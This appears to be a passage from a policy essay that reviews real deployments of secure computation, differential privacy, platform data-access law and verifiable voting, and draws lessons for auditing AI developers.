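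A state that has broken the rule cannot honestly prove that it complied, so it must refuse or cheat. Refusing is less suspicious when honest states also have reasons to keep inspectors out. The more of their secrets a proof protects, the fewer reasons honest states have to refuse, and the more suspicious a refusal becomes.

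## Cases where secure computation allowed data to be shared

Like states, companies and government departments keep harmless facts to themselves. Since 2008, some of them have used secure multiparty computation to pool figures that they wouldn't show one another. The people who built these systems usually say that secrecy had blocked cooperation until the cryptography was available. Testing that claim means asking whether an accountant whom everyone trusted would have worked as well.

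### The sugar beet auction

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets under contract to Danisco, the only company in the country that processed them. When the European Union cut its support for the crop, many contracts needed to move to farms that could still grow beets profitably, but there was no national market for these contracts. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* describes the auction that Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues built to create one.

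A farmer's bids show how productive he is and how badly he needs money. Danisco was renegotiating its contracts with the farmers and could have used that knowledge against them, so the farmers didn't want it to run the auction. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contracts and held some as security for farmers' debts.

Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the researchers therefore acted together as the auctioneer. Each farmer said how much he would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and his computer split every number into encrypted shares for the three parties' servers. Any two of the parties could have read the bids by working together, but one alone could not.

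The servers had to find the price at which total demand met total supply. Shared numbers are easy to add but harder to compare. To compare demand with supply, the servers masked the difference between them with a large random number that none of the servers knew, revealed the masked result, and jointly worked out whether the difference was positive. Each comparison halved the range of possible prices, so about 12 were enough. The results of these comparisons revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can work them out.

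The auction took place on 14 January 2008 with 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*. Partisia, which sells the technology, reports in *World's first commercial use of multi-party computation* that the auction ran every year until 2015, when the industry no longer needed it.

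Multiparty computation probably made the exchange quicker to agree on, rather than making it possible. Bogetoft and colleagues admit that a cheap electronic market, "secure or not", was a major attraction. The parties rejected a consultancy as too expensive, but the researchers were working for free, which skewed the comparison in favour of multiparty computation. With a consultancy, Danisco and the growers would also have had to agree on who could see the bids and who was responsible if they leaked, and that argument might have stopped the project. A secure hardware box would have raised the same problem, since somebody has to install it, update it and back it up.

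In a survey after the bidding, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential, and 3% disagreed. The survey didn't cover farmers who hadn't bid. It also doesn't show that multiparty computation reassured anyone, and Bogetoft and colleagues accept that most farmers would have had no idea what it was. The farmers may simply have trusted their own association, which ran one of the three servers.

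### Wages in Boston

The organisers of a pay study in Boston could not find a trusted third party to hold the wage data. More than 50 large employers had signed a pledge to help close the gap between men's and women's pay. According to slides by Varia (2021), a computer scientist who worked on the project, the pledge included contributing data to a report that a third party would compile. But Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* recounts that the companies' lawyers and personnel managers wouldn't let the data leave their servers, and that no institution would risk hosting it. A local university had agreed to do the study but refused to take on the liability.

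*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Boston Women's Workforce Council collected pay data from employers for a study. Each employer entered its pay totals in a web page that looked like a spreadsheet. The page added a large random number to each total and sent the masked total to a server at Boston University. The page also encrypted the random numbers so that only the council could read them. The university added up the masked totals, and the council added up the random numbers and subtracted their sum from the university's result. This gave the council the total for all employers, but neither the council nor the university could see any one employer's figures unless the two colluded.

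The team had considered more powerful systems. One required the council to run its own server, which it lacked the skills to do. Another relied on three servers in Europe, and employers might not have known what legal remedy they had if the operators colluded. The team chose a method it could explain on a whiteboard, but still spent nearly two years discussing it with executives, personnel staff and lawyers. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues say in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that this simplicity was critical in explaining the project to employers.

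The companies' lawyers cared mostly about liability, and the method helped because neither the university nor the council would hold data that it could lose. Even so, they made the university sign a non-disclosure agreement for data it was not meant to see. Their caution may have been justified, because the university also supplied the web page, and a dishonest programmer there could have changed it to send the figures unmasked. The 2016 version encrypted the random numbers with a 1,024-bit RSA key and used the same key for every employer in a session. Anyone who kept a copy of that session's database could now recover all the figures with a large enough cluster of GPUs.

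By 2017 the study covered 114 employers and 166,705 people, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and Hispanic women earned 49. *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) reports that the overall gap between men and women later fell from 30 cents to 21. Employers choose whether to take part, so some of that change may reflect which employers joined.

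The Boston wage-gap study is the best evidence that secure computation can make cooperation possible where it had been blocked, because people had already tried the obvious alternative and it had failed. But it failed because nobody wanted to risk being sued, and a law could also have removed that risk.

### Estonian students and their taxes

In Estonia, researchers ran the same study with and without secure computation. Of the students who enrolled in computing degrees between 2006 and 2012, 43% had dropped out by the end of 2012, and universities suspected that employers were hiring students too early. To check this, the researchers had to link the education ministry's records to the tax authority's. The ministry could share its records under a non-disclosure agreement, but tax secrecy law stopped the tax authority from doing the same.

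The authority did have a procedure for researchers. It released incomes for groups of similar people, without saying which income belonged to whom, and left out any group with fewer than three members. This rule removes people with unusual histories. In a 2014 trial that Bogdanov (2015) describes, the rule excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of doctoral students.

*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the education ministry and the tax authority used secure computation to analyse their records together. They split the records into shares and uploaded them to three servers, run by the finance ministry's IT centre, the state's information systems authority, and Cybernetica, the company that makes the software. All three operators signed a contract not to collude. The analysts could send only queries from an agreed plan, and received only summary statistics.

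In January 2014, after a long review and a meeting, Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate replied that the project would not be processing personal data and so needed no permission. Lawyers at the University of Göttingen later agreed, but warned that each new study would need its own check to make sure the results didn't identify anyone. The finance ministry's IT centre then reviewed the source code. It found the engineering good but had nobody who could judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers' review of the methods.

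Preparing more than ten million tax records and 600,000 education records took 384 hours of computation, or 16 days. An ordinary database would probably have needed minutes. The work stretched over fifteen weeks, partly because the analysts couldn't read the data and so couldn't see some mistakes. The software treated a sum as missing if any income in it was missing, so most students appeared to earn nothing. Correcting this took six days, and the analysts lost another eight when one of them ran the old script by mistake. Someone also mislabelled the students' status, but the graphs looked plausible enough that nobody noticed until late in the study. The operators shut the servers down on the agreed date, so the final report lacked some graphs.

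The study found that computing undergraduates worked no more than other undergraduates, so jobs alone could not explain why fewer of them graduated on time. The parallel study, which used groups of at least three only for the education data, lost 10% to 30% of the students, and its estimates of how many worked were off by 4% to 13%. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017) also found substantial differences between the two sets of results. Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study* describes a later project that used the same software to study pupils with special educational needs.

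The old procedure could therefore have answered the question, but less accurately. Tax law also allowed a few named organisations to receive personal tax data for government statistics, so one of them might have linked the records itself. Secure computation let researchers who could not legally receive the tax data work with better data than the old procedure offered, but it took a long time.

### Advertisers and their customers

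Many commercial uses of secure computation don't involve partners who are reluctant to share data. For example, Varia lists services that protect cryptographic keys by splitting each key among several machines, which makes it harder to steal.

When a shop advertises with Google, Google knows who saw the advertisement, and the shop knows who bought the product and what they paid. The shop wants to know how much the people who saw the advertisement spent in total, but neither company wants to hand over its list. In 2019, Google released code called Private Join and Compute to solve this problem. Each company turns its customers' identifiers into numbers and raises them to a secret power, and then the other company raises the results to its own secret power. Since (*x*^*a*)^*b* equals (*x*^*b*)^*a*, a customer on both lists ends up with the same scrambled number on each, and Google can count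 the matches without knowing who they are. The shop also attaches the amount each customer spent, encrypted homomorphically so that Google can add up the amounts for the matches without decrypting them. The shop then decrypts the total.

Each company runs its own server, so they don't need a third party. Data brokers had already matched customer lists for years, so the method mainly spares both companies from handing their lists to a broker. In its basic form, it also assumes that both sides choose their lists honestly. A shop that submitted one real customer and thousands of invented ones would learn whether that customer had seen the advertisement. The customers have no say in any of this, which is Veale's main objection to such systems.

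### When the law requires the data

Massachusetts has since extended the Boston project to the whole state, but it uses a law instead of secure computation to protect the data. A 2024 act requires employers with at least 100 workers to file a form giving their employees' sex, race and type of job. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes companies masking their figures before sending them, as in the Boston study. But according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*, employers upload an ordinary PDF or image to a state website, and the law keeps the forms out of public records.

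According to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), software reads the employers' forms on computers that have never been connected to the internet, and staff correct large errors by hand. The team then uses multiparty computation for the analysis and differential privacy for the published tables. The cryptography protects the data from later theft, but the employers have already shown the state readable figures.

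The 2026 report covers 760,000 workers at private and nonprofit employers, about 37% of the workforce that the forms should cover. Some employers' forms were illegible or in the wrong format, and the team could use only 1,526 of 2,294 submissions. Private employers' forms contain no pay data, because the state copies a federal form that no longer asks for it. So the state acted as the trusted third party that Boston had lacked, but for less sensitive information than the wages that the voluntary study still collects under stronger protection.

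Other governments are at an earlier stage. *Secure Multiparty Computation*, from America's DataHub Consortium, describes a $1.35 million federal project, scheduled from September 2025 to August 2026, to obtain data from several organisations and publish joint statistics. The consortium has found so far that potential partners respond better when asked which arrangements their own legal rules would allow. In Europe, Talviste's *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (2025) presents a shared service for national statistical offices, partly because some won't accept a single trusted body collecting everyone's data. Talviste also says that the technology is difficult to deploy and that starting from scratch for every pilot is wasteful. Cybernetica reports that the project has produced a specification and a small prototype.

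### A survey that didn't need it

Failures are harder to find because few people write papers about systems that nobody used. In 2004 Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues designed a secure computation for the Taulbee Survey, in which American computer science departments report data including staff salaries. Bogdanov and colleagues say the technology was ready but met resistance during deployment. They compare this to their own trouble convincing officials that an unfamiliar method reduced risk.

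The Computing Research Association's survey has continued without secure computation. The departments already trusted the association, so they had little reason to want protection from it. If Boston's employers had trusted a local institution in the same way, the wage study might also have gone ahead without secure computation. ODI's *PETs in Practice*, a study of the Boston project, notes that there are still few cases from which other organisations can learn. Because there are so few, and most are successes, nobody can say how often secure computation persuades reluctant owners to share their data.

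### Mathematics and institutions

In all three older cases, almost nobody who agreed to share data could check the cryptography. The farmers relied on their association, the Estonian officials on peer review and a regulator's letter, and Boston's lawyers on a non-disclosure agreement. Lapets and colleagues say that their design relies on incentives from existing privacy law "rather than trying to supplant it".

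The mathematics still mattered because it changed what the institutions had to promise. Bogetoft and colleagues describe secure computation as a way to "choose not to know". A university can't lose wage data it never holds, and a ministry that keeps one of the servers can end a study by switching it off. A lawyer can use these facts without understanding the mathematics. The Estonian regulator's letter suggests that a clear legal ruling may then matter more than a faster protocol.

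That supports Trask and colleagues' prediction that small organisations could take on sensitive audits, and it probably holds for audits of AI models too.

### Partners who might lie

Other features of these projects carry over less well to AI audits. The Danish, Estonian and Boston systems were secure only if their operators followed the protocol, which was a reasonable assumption because the operators wanted the projects to work. To audit a hostile state, verifiers would need protocols that protect against participants who deviate. These exist, and Bogdanov and colleagues mention one that researchers evaluated with banks on 2,500 records. But no such protocol verifies inputs by itself.

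The participants in these projects had little reason to enter false numbers. A Danish farmer who exaggerated what he would pay might have had to buy at that price. The Estonian data were tax and degree records that officials had already collected for other purposes. In Boston, nobody would see an individual employer's figures, so an employer would have earned no praise by inflating women's pay. The average employer in 2017 also had less than 1% of the workers, so overstating its women's pay by 10% would have moved the combined average by less than 0.1%.

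An AI developer under inspection is in the opposite position, because the result is its own figure, and reporting a false one might let it sell a dangerous model. Pooling also can't hide that figure, because there are no others to combine it with. Lapets and colleagues required at least five employers before the server would allow a total, because a total from one employer would reveal that employer's figure. If enough laboratories wanted to publish a joint count of security incidents, for example, they could use the Boston method to do so without revealing which laboratories had them. A regulator asking about one laboratory has no group to pool and can't assume that the laboratory wants the result published.

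The projects also knew in advance what they wanted to compute, whether a price, a set of averages or a list of queries. Even so, the Estonian analysts missed a serious error for weeks because they couldn't see the records. An auditor looking for unknown faults in an AI model would have the same problem.

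## Researchers' access to social media data

Social media companies are in a similar position to AI developers in some ways. Researchers who ask for Facebook's data want to study Facebook itself, and the company may not like what they find. Facebook also holds nearly all the evidence, much of which concerns private individuals. Since 2018, researchers have sought this evidence through privacy technology, joint projects with company staff, and the law.

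### Social Science One

In March 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The next month, Facebook executives Schrage and Ginsberg (2018) promised in *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media’s Impact* that independent scholars would set an agenda for research on elections and that charitable foundations would fund it.

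Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford ran the project through a new organisation, Social Science One. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) explains its design. A company won't give the same researcher both full access to its data and freedom to publish, so they gave each to a different group. A commission of senior academics would see everything, sign confidentiality agreements, and give up the right to publish without the company's approval. Other academics would receive selected data and publish what they liked. The commission would vouch for the data, and would have to tell the public if the company broke its side of the agreement.

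Social Science One's *Public Launch* in July 2018 offered researchers about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. The data would cover almost every public link that Facebook users had clicked on, including when they clicked and what types of people they were. King and Persily expected to have it ready in about two months, but it took twenty months.

In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily explain that most of the delay came from negotiating with Facebook over its increasingly cautious view of privacy law. The company sometimes argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but they accepted that Facebook, which had paid a fine of five billion dollars after the Cambridge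 Analytica affair, would pay if they were wrong about the law.

In the meantime, researchers had to work with substitutes. Social Science One announced a dataset of about 32 million links that showed only how often people had shared each one publicly. In August 2019 the foundations complained that the 83 scholars they were funding had only part of the promised data, and that some could not complete their projects. They recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the rest by 30 September (Nelson 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). Facebook released another dataset that month, but the Hewlett Foundation and its partners decided not to extend their support.

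The full dataset arrived in February 2020, with more than ten trillion numbers about 38 million links. Nayak (2020) announced in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* that 60 researchers at 30 universities would have access. King and Persily had thought it would be enough to group the data, vet the researchers and monitor their analyses, but Facebook's lawyers disagreed. After more than a year of discussion, the lawyers accepted differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem".

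Facebook's release is therefore some of the better evidence that a privacy-enhancing technology can persuade a reluctant owner to share data. As in Boston, the technology worked mainly by reducing a legal risk. Facebook was also under unusual pressure to share something, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress about the project.

### What the noise allowed

Facebook added random noise to its counts of how many people in each group had viewed, clicked on or shared each link. Suppose the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 10. A link that three people shared might then appear with 18 shares, or with minus 9. But the errors partly cancel when a researcher adds up many counts, so the noise in a total of 10,000 counts has a standard deviation of only 1,000. That is small if the counts average 3 and the true total is 30,000, but it is more than three times the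 true total if they average 0.03 and the true total is 300.

Noise can also distort the estimated relationship between two columns of data. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to see how clicks rise with shares. If the true share counts have variance *V* and the noise added to them has variance σ², the slope shrinks on average to *V*/(*V* + σ²) of its true value. When the two variances are equal, the effect looks half as big as it is. With more variables, the noise can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) provides corrections for averages and simple models, which work because the researcher knows how much noise Facebook added. The corrected results are less certain, much as if the researcher had a sample instead of the whole dataset.

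Researchers could still follow American users' engagement with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020, as Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) did in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*. Engagement began to rise in 2018 and to fall in 2020, each time around a major change to Facebook's news feed. After both turning points, the gap between what liberals and conservatives read widened, and the average quality of the news they read fell.

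The noise had almost no effect on these results because the totals were so large. But Fraxanet and colleagues had to choose their sites from the most viewed 1%, since the data on less popular sites would have been too noisy to use. These popular sites accounted for more than 77% of views, so they were a reasonable basis for studying what most people read. A researcher looking for a small disinformation campaign would have had much more trouble. Fraxanet and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a few very active users caused the trends, because the data contained no individual histories.

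Another privacy measure distorted the data more than the noise did. Facebook left out any link that fewer than about 100 people had shared publicly, to keep researchers from seeing things like private photo albums. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with records from Nielsen, a market research company that tracks the browsing of a representative group of Americans. In December 2018, fake news sites received 2.5% of the Nielsen group's clicks from Facebook, but 10% of the clicks in Facebook's dataset.

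The 100-share rule explains most of that difference. Publishers of fake news want strangers to pass it on, so 84% of the fake news links in the Nielsen sample had enough public shares to appear in Facebook's dataset. Only 50% of links to other news and 23% of all remaining links did. If a researcher drops the links missing from Facebook's dataset, the share of clicks in the Nielsen sample going to fake news rises from 2.5% to about 7%. The sample had only 1,000 links, few of them to fake news, but Facebook's investigation also found that users were more likely to share false news publicly.

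Allen and colleagues would have preferred Facebook to drop the rule and rely on differential privacy alone. Researchers can allow for noise of a known size, but they can't correct for missing links without outside data such as Nielsen's.

### Half the American users

The other part of the gap, between 7% and 10%, came from a mistake. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out all American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users there. The Washington Post's *Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists* (2021) reports that at least 110 researchers received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. Some researchers said they had lost months of work.

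Neither the company nor Social Science One had noticed the problem. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found it by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021). In December 2019, he and other European advisers to the project had already signed Social Science One's *Public statement*, which asked public authorities to help set up independent audits of platforms' data. They warned that without such audits, all findings depended on trusting the platforms to provide complete and accurate data.

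Output privacy worked in this project, but input verification was missing. Differential privacy protected the users in the dataset regardless of whether it was complete, and a cryptographic commitment to the incomplete file would not have revealed that half the users were missing. King and Persily had given their commission the job of vouching for the data, but the error remained for more than eighteen months. A right to see all the data is of limited use unless someone has the time and the duty to check it.

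The privacy measures may have delayed discovery of the error. Cody Buntain, a member of the consortium, told the Post that with richer data, researchers would have found it sooner through routine checks. Estonia's analysts had the same difficulty finding errors in records they couldn't read.

When Facebook supplied corrected data, Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis in an addendum to their original note (2022). In the corrected dataset, fake news received 7% of clicks, the same as in the Nielsen sample after they removed the links that broke the 100-share rule. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests that it wasn't deliberate, but researchers could work that out only after the company had corrected it. Giglietto's comparison also succeeded because Facebook had published two inconsistent sets of figures, which a company that wanted to mislead researchers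 would have made consistent.

### Independence by permission

For the 2020 US election, Meta, then called Facebook, tried working directly with outside academics. They changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram and measured the effects. In one experiment, posts appeared in chronological order instead of being ranked by an algorithm. In others, users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources or no reshared posts.

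New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) took part in a research project on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that Meta did not pay the outside researchers.

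The algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but changing them did not measurably reduce polarisation during the study. Removing reshared posts made people less informed about politics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, reports that removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

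Noisy totals could not have answered these questions, since only Meta could change people's feeds. But Meta also gained influence over the research. The project invited Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison as an independent observer. He found the work rigorous and trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission", according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, and did not think other projects should copy it.

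One of Wagner's concerns was the order of the studies. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he recalls that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to find little and pushed to finish them first. The first headlines would then suggest that the platforms did no great harm to democracy and needed no new regulation. Meta could have influenced public debate this way without changing any results.

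In early November 2020, partway through the experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to push down unreliable election news. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the new algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported. The study of the chronological feed had compared it with whatever algorithm Facebook was using at the time, so the feed its comparison group saw changed during the experiment.

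Suppose that in a month Facebook's usual algorithm shows someone 100 posts from unreliable sources, the emergency version shows 76, and a chronological feed shows 90. An experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm shows people fewer unreliable posts than the chronological feed does, while the same experiment in an ordinary month would find that it shows them more. The study did find more unreliable content in the chronological feed, but Bagchi's criticism makes it doubtful that this result holds in normal times. The criticism casts less doubt on the finding about polarisation, which would be wrong only if the usual algorithm affected people's opinions in ways that the emergency version did not.

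Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, which published the paper, decided it needed no correction. But he ran an editorial to alert readers to the criticism, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Readers of the paper needed to know about the changes Meta made, even if the researchers already knew about every one.

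If Facebook had published a cryptographic fingerprint of its ranking code and settings each day, anyone could have seen that they changed in early November. The fingerprints would not have shown what the changes did, but they would have led people to ask about them four years earlier.

### The Dailymotion pilot

The Christchurch Call is a group of more than 120 governments, companies and civil society organisations that formed after a terrorist murdered worshippers at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. In 2023 it sponsored a trial in which outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study the recommendations of Dailymotion, a French video platform. Beers and Toner describe how the trial worked.

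Dailymotion put a table of videos on a secure server. The table listed each video's title and tags and how strongly Dailymotion's algorithm had recommended it. The researchers wrote and tested their code on mock data, as in the later trial with GPT-2. They then proposed to ask whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and explained how their code would answer the question. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and ran the code on the real table. The researchers received only the result, which was that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

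The method gives more accurate results than Social Science One's. Facebook had to prepare a single dataset to serve every possible use, so it added noise to everything, whereas Dailymotion could approve one calculation and return an exact answer. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion and the researchers also avoided a long legal review, because nobody outside the company saw the data.

The pilot showed that the method works when a company wants to help. But Dailymotion supplied the table, and the procedure didn't check that it was complete. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted records as a possible feature of future versions. Dailymotion could also have refused the question, as could any platform that expected an embarrassing answer, so a reassuring result from a volunteer is little evidence about platforms that don't volunteer.

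### Article 40 and the right to ask

Twenty months of negotiation led King and Persily to urge the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to protect companies that share data with researchers, and even to make sharing compulsory. After the 2021 error, Persily again called for regulation. In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have required social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved.

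Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 lets researchers obtain data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work, can keep the data safe, and needs the data to study a "systemic risk", such as a threat to elections or to children's health. If she qualifies, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.

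The platform then has fifteen days to object, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Dailymotion could have turned down a question without giving a reason, but a platform that wants to keep data secret under Article 40 has to convince the regulator.

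The Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025. The regulator decides how researchers get access, and can require them to use a secure environment from which they can't remove the raw data. This makes it harder for platforms to object that access would expose their secrets. Platforms must also supply documentation such as codebooks and change logs. If those logs covered the ranking system, readers could learn about changes to it without waiting four years, as they did for 63 of them.

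Enforcement began with a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers collect data that anyone can already see on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too burdensome. Meta had also closed CrowdTangle, its own tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. In December 2025, after an investigation of nearly two years, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing such researchers. Privacy can hardly explain a refusal to let academics collect public posts, so these cases support the sceptics who doubt that secrecy was the real obstacle.

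The right to non-public data is much newer. By December 2026, researchers had been able to use it for about thirteen months, less time than Facebook took to release its links. A good measure of the law will be how often platforms object on trade-secret grounds and how often regulators agree with them.

Law and technology have so far overcome different obstacles. Differential privacy let Facebook release data that its lawyers believed it could not otherwise share, but it gave nobody the power to demand more. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act provides that power within limits, but a court order can't make a release safe for the people whose data it contains. Neither guarantees that the data are complete. However, the Act also lets the Commission inspect a platform's premises and demand access to its databases and algorithms. Those powers would have been a better way to discover that half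 of Facebook's American users were missing from the data than waiting for someone to notice an inconsistency.

### From news feeds to AI models

An auditor of an AI company would face several of the same problems. The company would hold the logs and could leave out an important group of users, by accident or on purpose. It might change the model during the audit, as Facebook changed its feed, or welcome some questions and discourage others. Daily cryptographic commitments to the model and its settings would expose changes, and outside records would help to test whether the logs were complete, as the Nielsen panel's did for Facebook. A representative group of volunteers could provide such records for a chatbot by sharing their conversations, but no such panel could exist for a model that a company used only internally.

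People who study social media cannot rerun the 2020 election with a different news feed. AI auditors can ask a model the same question a thousand times, then change one word and try again, so they depend less on the company's records to learn how it behaves.

Facebook mainly worried about releasing data on its users, whereas an AI developer also wants to protect its weights and methods, which differential privacy doesn't hide.

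Delay would also harm an AI audit more than it harms research on social media. Fraxanet and colleagues could still learn from data in 2024 about links that people had shared in 2017, because the history of news on Facebook remains interesting. If a safety audit of an AI model took as long to arrange as Facebook's dataset did, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the auditors began.

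## Verifiable voting and public trust in cryptographic proof

Someone auditing an AI system can hire cryptographers to check a proof, but most people affected by the result will have to trust someone else's judgment. Elections raise the same problem. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have designed systems that let anyone check a count without learning how anyone voted. A few American towns have tried them, and Estonia uses a related system nationwide, so there is some evidence on whether a sound proof persuades people who can't follow it.

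### From the ballot to the count

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check that a system recorded and counted their ballots correctly, without revealing how they voted. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes a free Microsoft toolkit that adds this ability to ordinary voting equipment.

Before the election, several people called guardians jointly create a public key. Anyone can encrypt a vote with this key, but decryption requires an agreed number of guardians.

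A voter then marks a paper ballot and feeds it into a scanner. For each candidate, the scanner encrypts a 1 if she chose that candidate and a 0 if she didn't. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that every encrypted number is a 0 or a 1, because otherwise a rigged scanner could encrypt a 50. It also prints a confirmation code, a fingerprint of the encrypted ballot. The code doesn't show how she voted, so she can't use it to sell her vote.

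The scanner might still have encrypted the wrong choices, so the voter can test it. Once she has the code, she either casts the ballot or cancels it. If she cancels, the system opens the encrypted ballot so that she can compare it with her choices, and she votes again on a fresh one. The scanner has to commit to a code before she indicates whether she will cast or cancel, so it can't falsify only the ballots that nobody will open.

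After the polls close, officials publish all the encrypted ballots with their codes, and each voter can look for hers. The guardians then decrypt only the totals. An encrypted vote *v* consists of two numbers, *g*^*r* and *K*^(*r* + *v*), where *g* is a public number, *K* is the public key, *r* is random, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Multiplying all the encrypted votes for one candidate adds up the exponents, which gives *g*^*R* and *K*^(*R* + *T*), where *R* is the sum of the random numbers and *T* is the candidate's total. The guardians use their secret shares to turn *g*^*R* into *K*^*R*, then divide *K*^(*R* + *T*) by *K*^*R* to get *K*^*T*. Since *T* can't exceed the number of votes, a computer can quickly find it by trying the possibilities. The guardians also publish a proof that they decrypted correctly.

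Anyone can write a program to check the whole record, and the project's website links to six independent ones. Even if all the guardians and officials conspired, they could not fake evidence for a false total, though enough guardians together could read individual votes. The proof doesn't show that the voters were eligible, so observers also have to compare the number of ballots with the public list of people who voted.

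### How many people have to check

If a share *p* of voters check their codes at random and someone alters *n* ballots, the chance that nobody catches an altered one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% of voters check and 100 ballots are altered, that chance is about 0.6%.

| Share of voters who check | Chance of missing 10 altered ballots | Chance of missing 100 | Chance of missing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
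| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | Under 0.001% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Under 0.001% |

Dark Reading's *Cryptographic Voting System Runs First Election* reported in 2009 that tampering is almost impossible to hide if about 2% of voters check their ballots. At that rate, the chance of detection depends on the number of altered ballots, not the size of the electorate. The claim therefore holds for a national election that a cheat could swing only by altering thousands of ballots, but not for a close village election, where a few could be enough.

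The formula also assumes that everyone who tries to check their vote succeeds, understands the result and is listened to if they report a problem. In one laboratory study, participants failed to verify their votes 53% of the time. At that rate, if 5% of voters tried to check, only 2.35% would succeed, and the chance that 100 altered ballots all go unreported would rise from 0.6% to 9%. If half of those who found a discrepancy blamed themselves and kept quiet, the chance would be 31%.

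Cheats could also target the ballots of people who left their codes behind in the polling station, rather than choosing ballots at random. As an optional defence, ElectionGuard can make each code depend on the previous one from the same machine. Altering an old ballot would then break the chain of codes, and any later voter who checked could reveal the change.

### Takoma Park and Estonia

Takoma Park, Maryland, used the Scantegrity II voting system for its city election in November 2009. Voters marked their ballots with a special pen that revealed codes printed in invisible ink, which they could copy down and look up online. About 66 of the 1,728 voters, just under 4%, checked their codes before the deadline for complaints.

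The organisers concluded that this was enough to detect any fraud that could have changed the outcome. They were right about the mayor's race, where a cheat would have had to switch 169 votes and the checks would have missed that less than 0.2% of the time. But the winner in Ward 6 led by only 138 votes to 61, so switching 39 would have changed the result. If voters there checked at the same rate as elsewhere, the checks would have missed that about one time in five.

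Takoma Park also counted the paper ballots by hand, which would have exposed such a fraud. The hand count found 48 valid votes for mayor that the scanner had missed because voters had marked outside the ovals. A proof that the system correctly added up the scanner's data would not have revealed those votes.

One voter complained that he had written down a 0 where the website showed an 8. Two independent auditors had checked the codes, so he had probably misread the digit, but he said a less trusting person would have thought he had proof of fraud. The website recorded 81 checks. One complaint is too few to estimate a rate from, but if a million people checked and complained equally often, officials would have to work out which of about 12,000 complaints were real.

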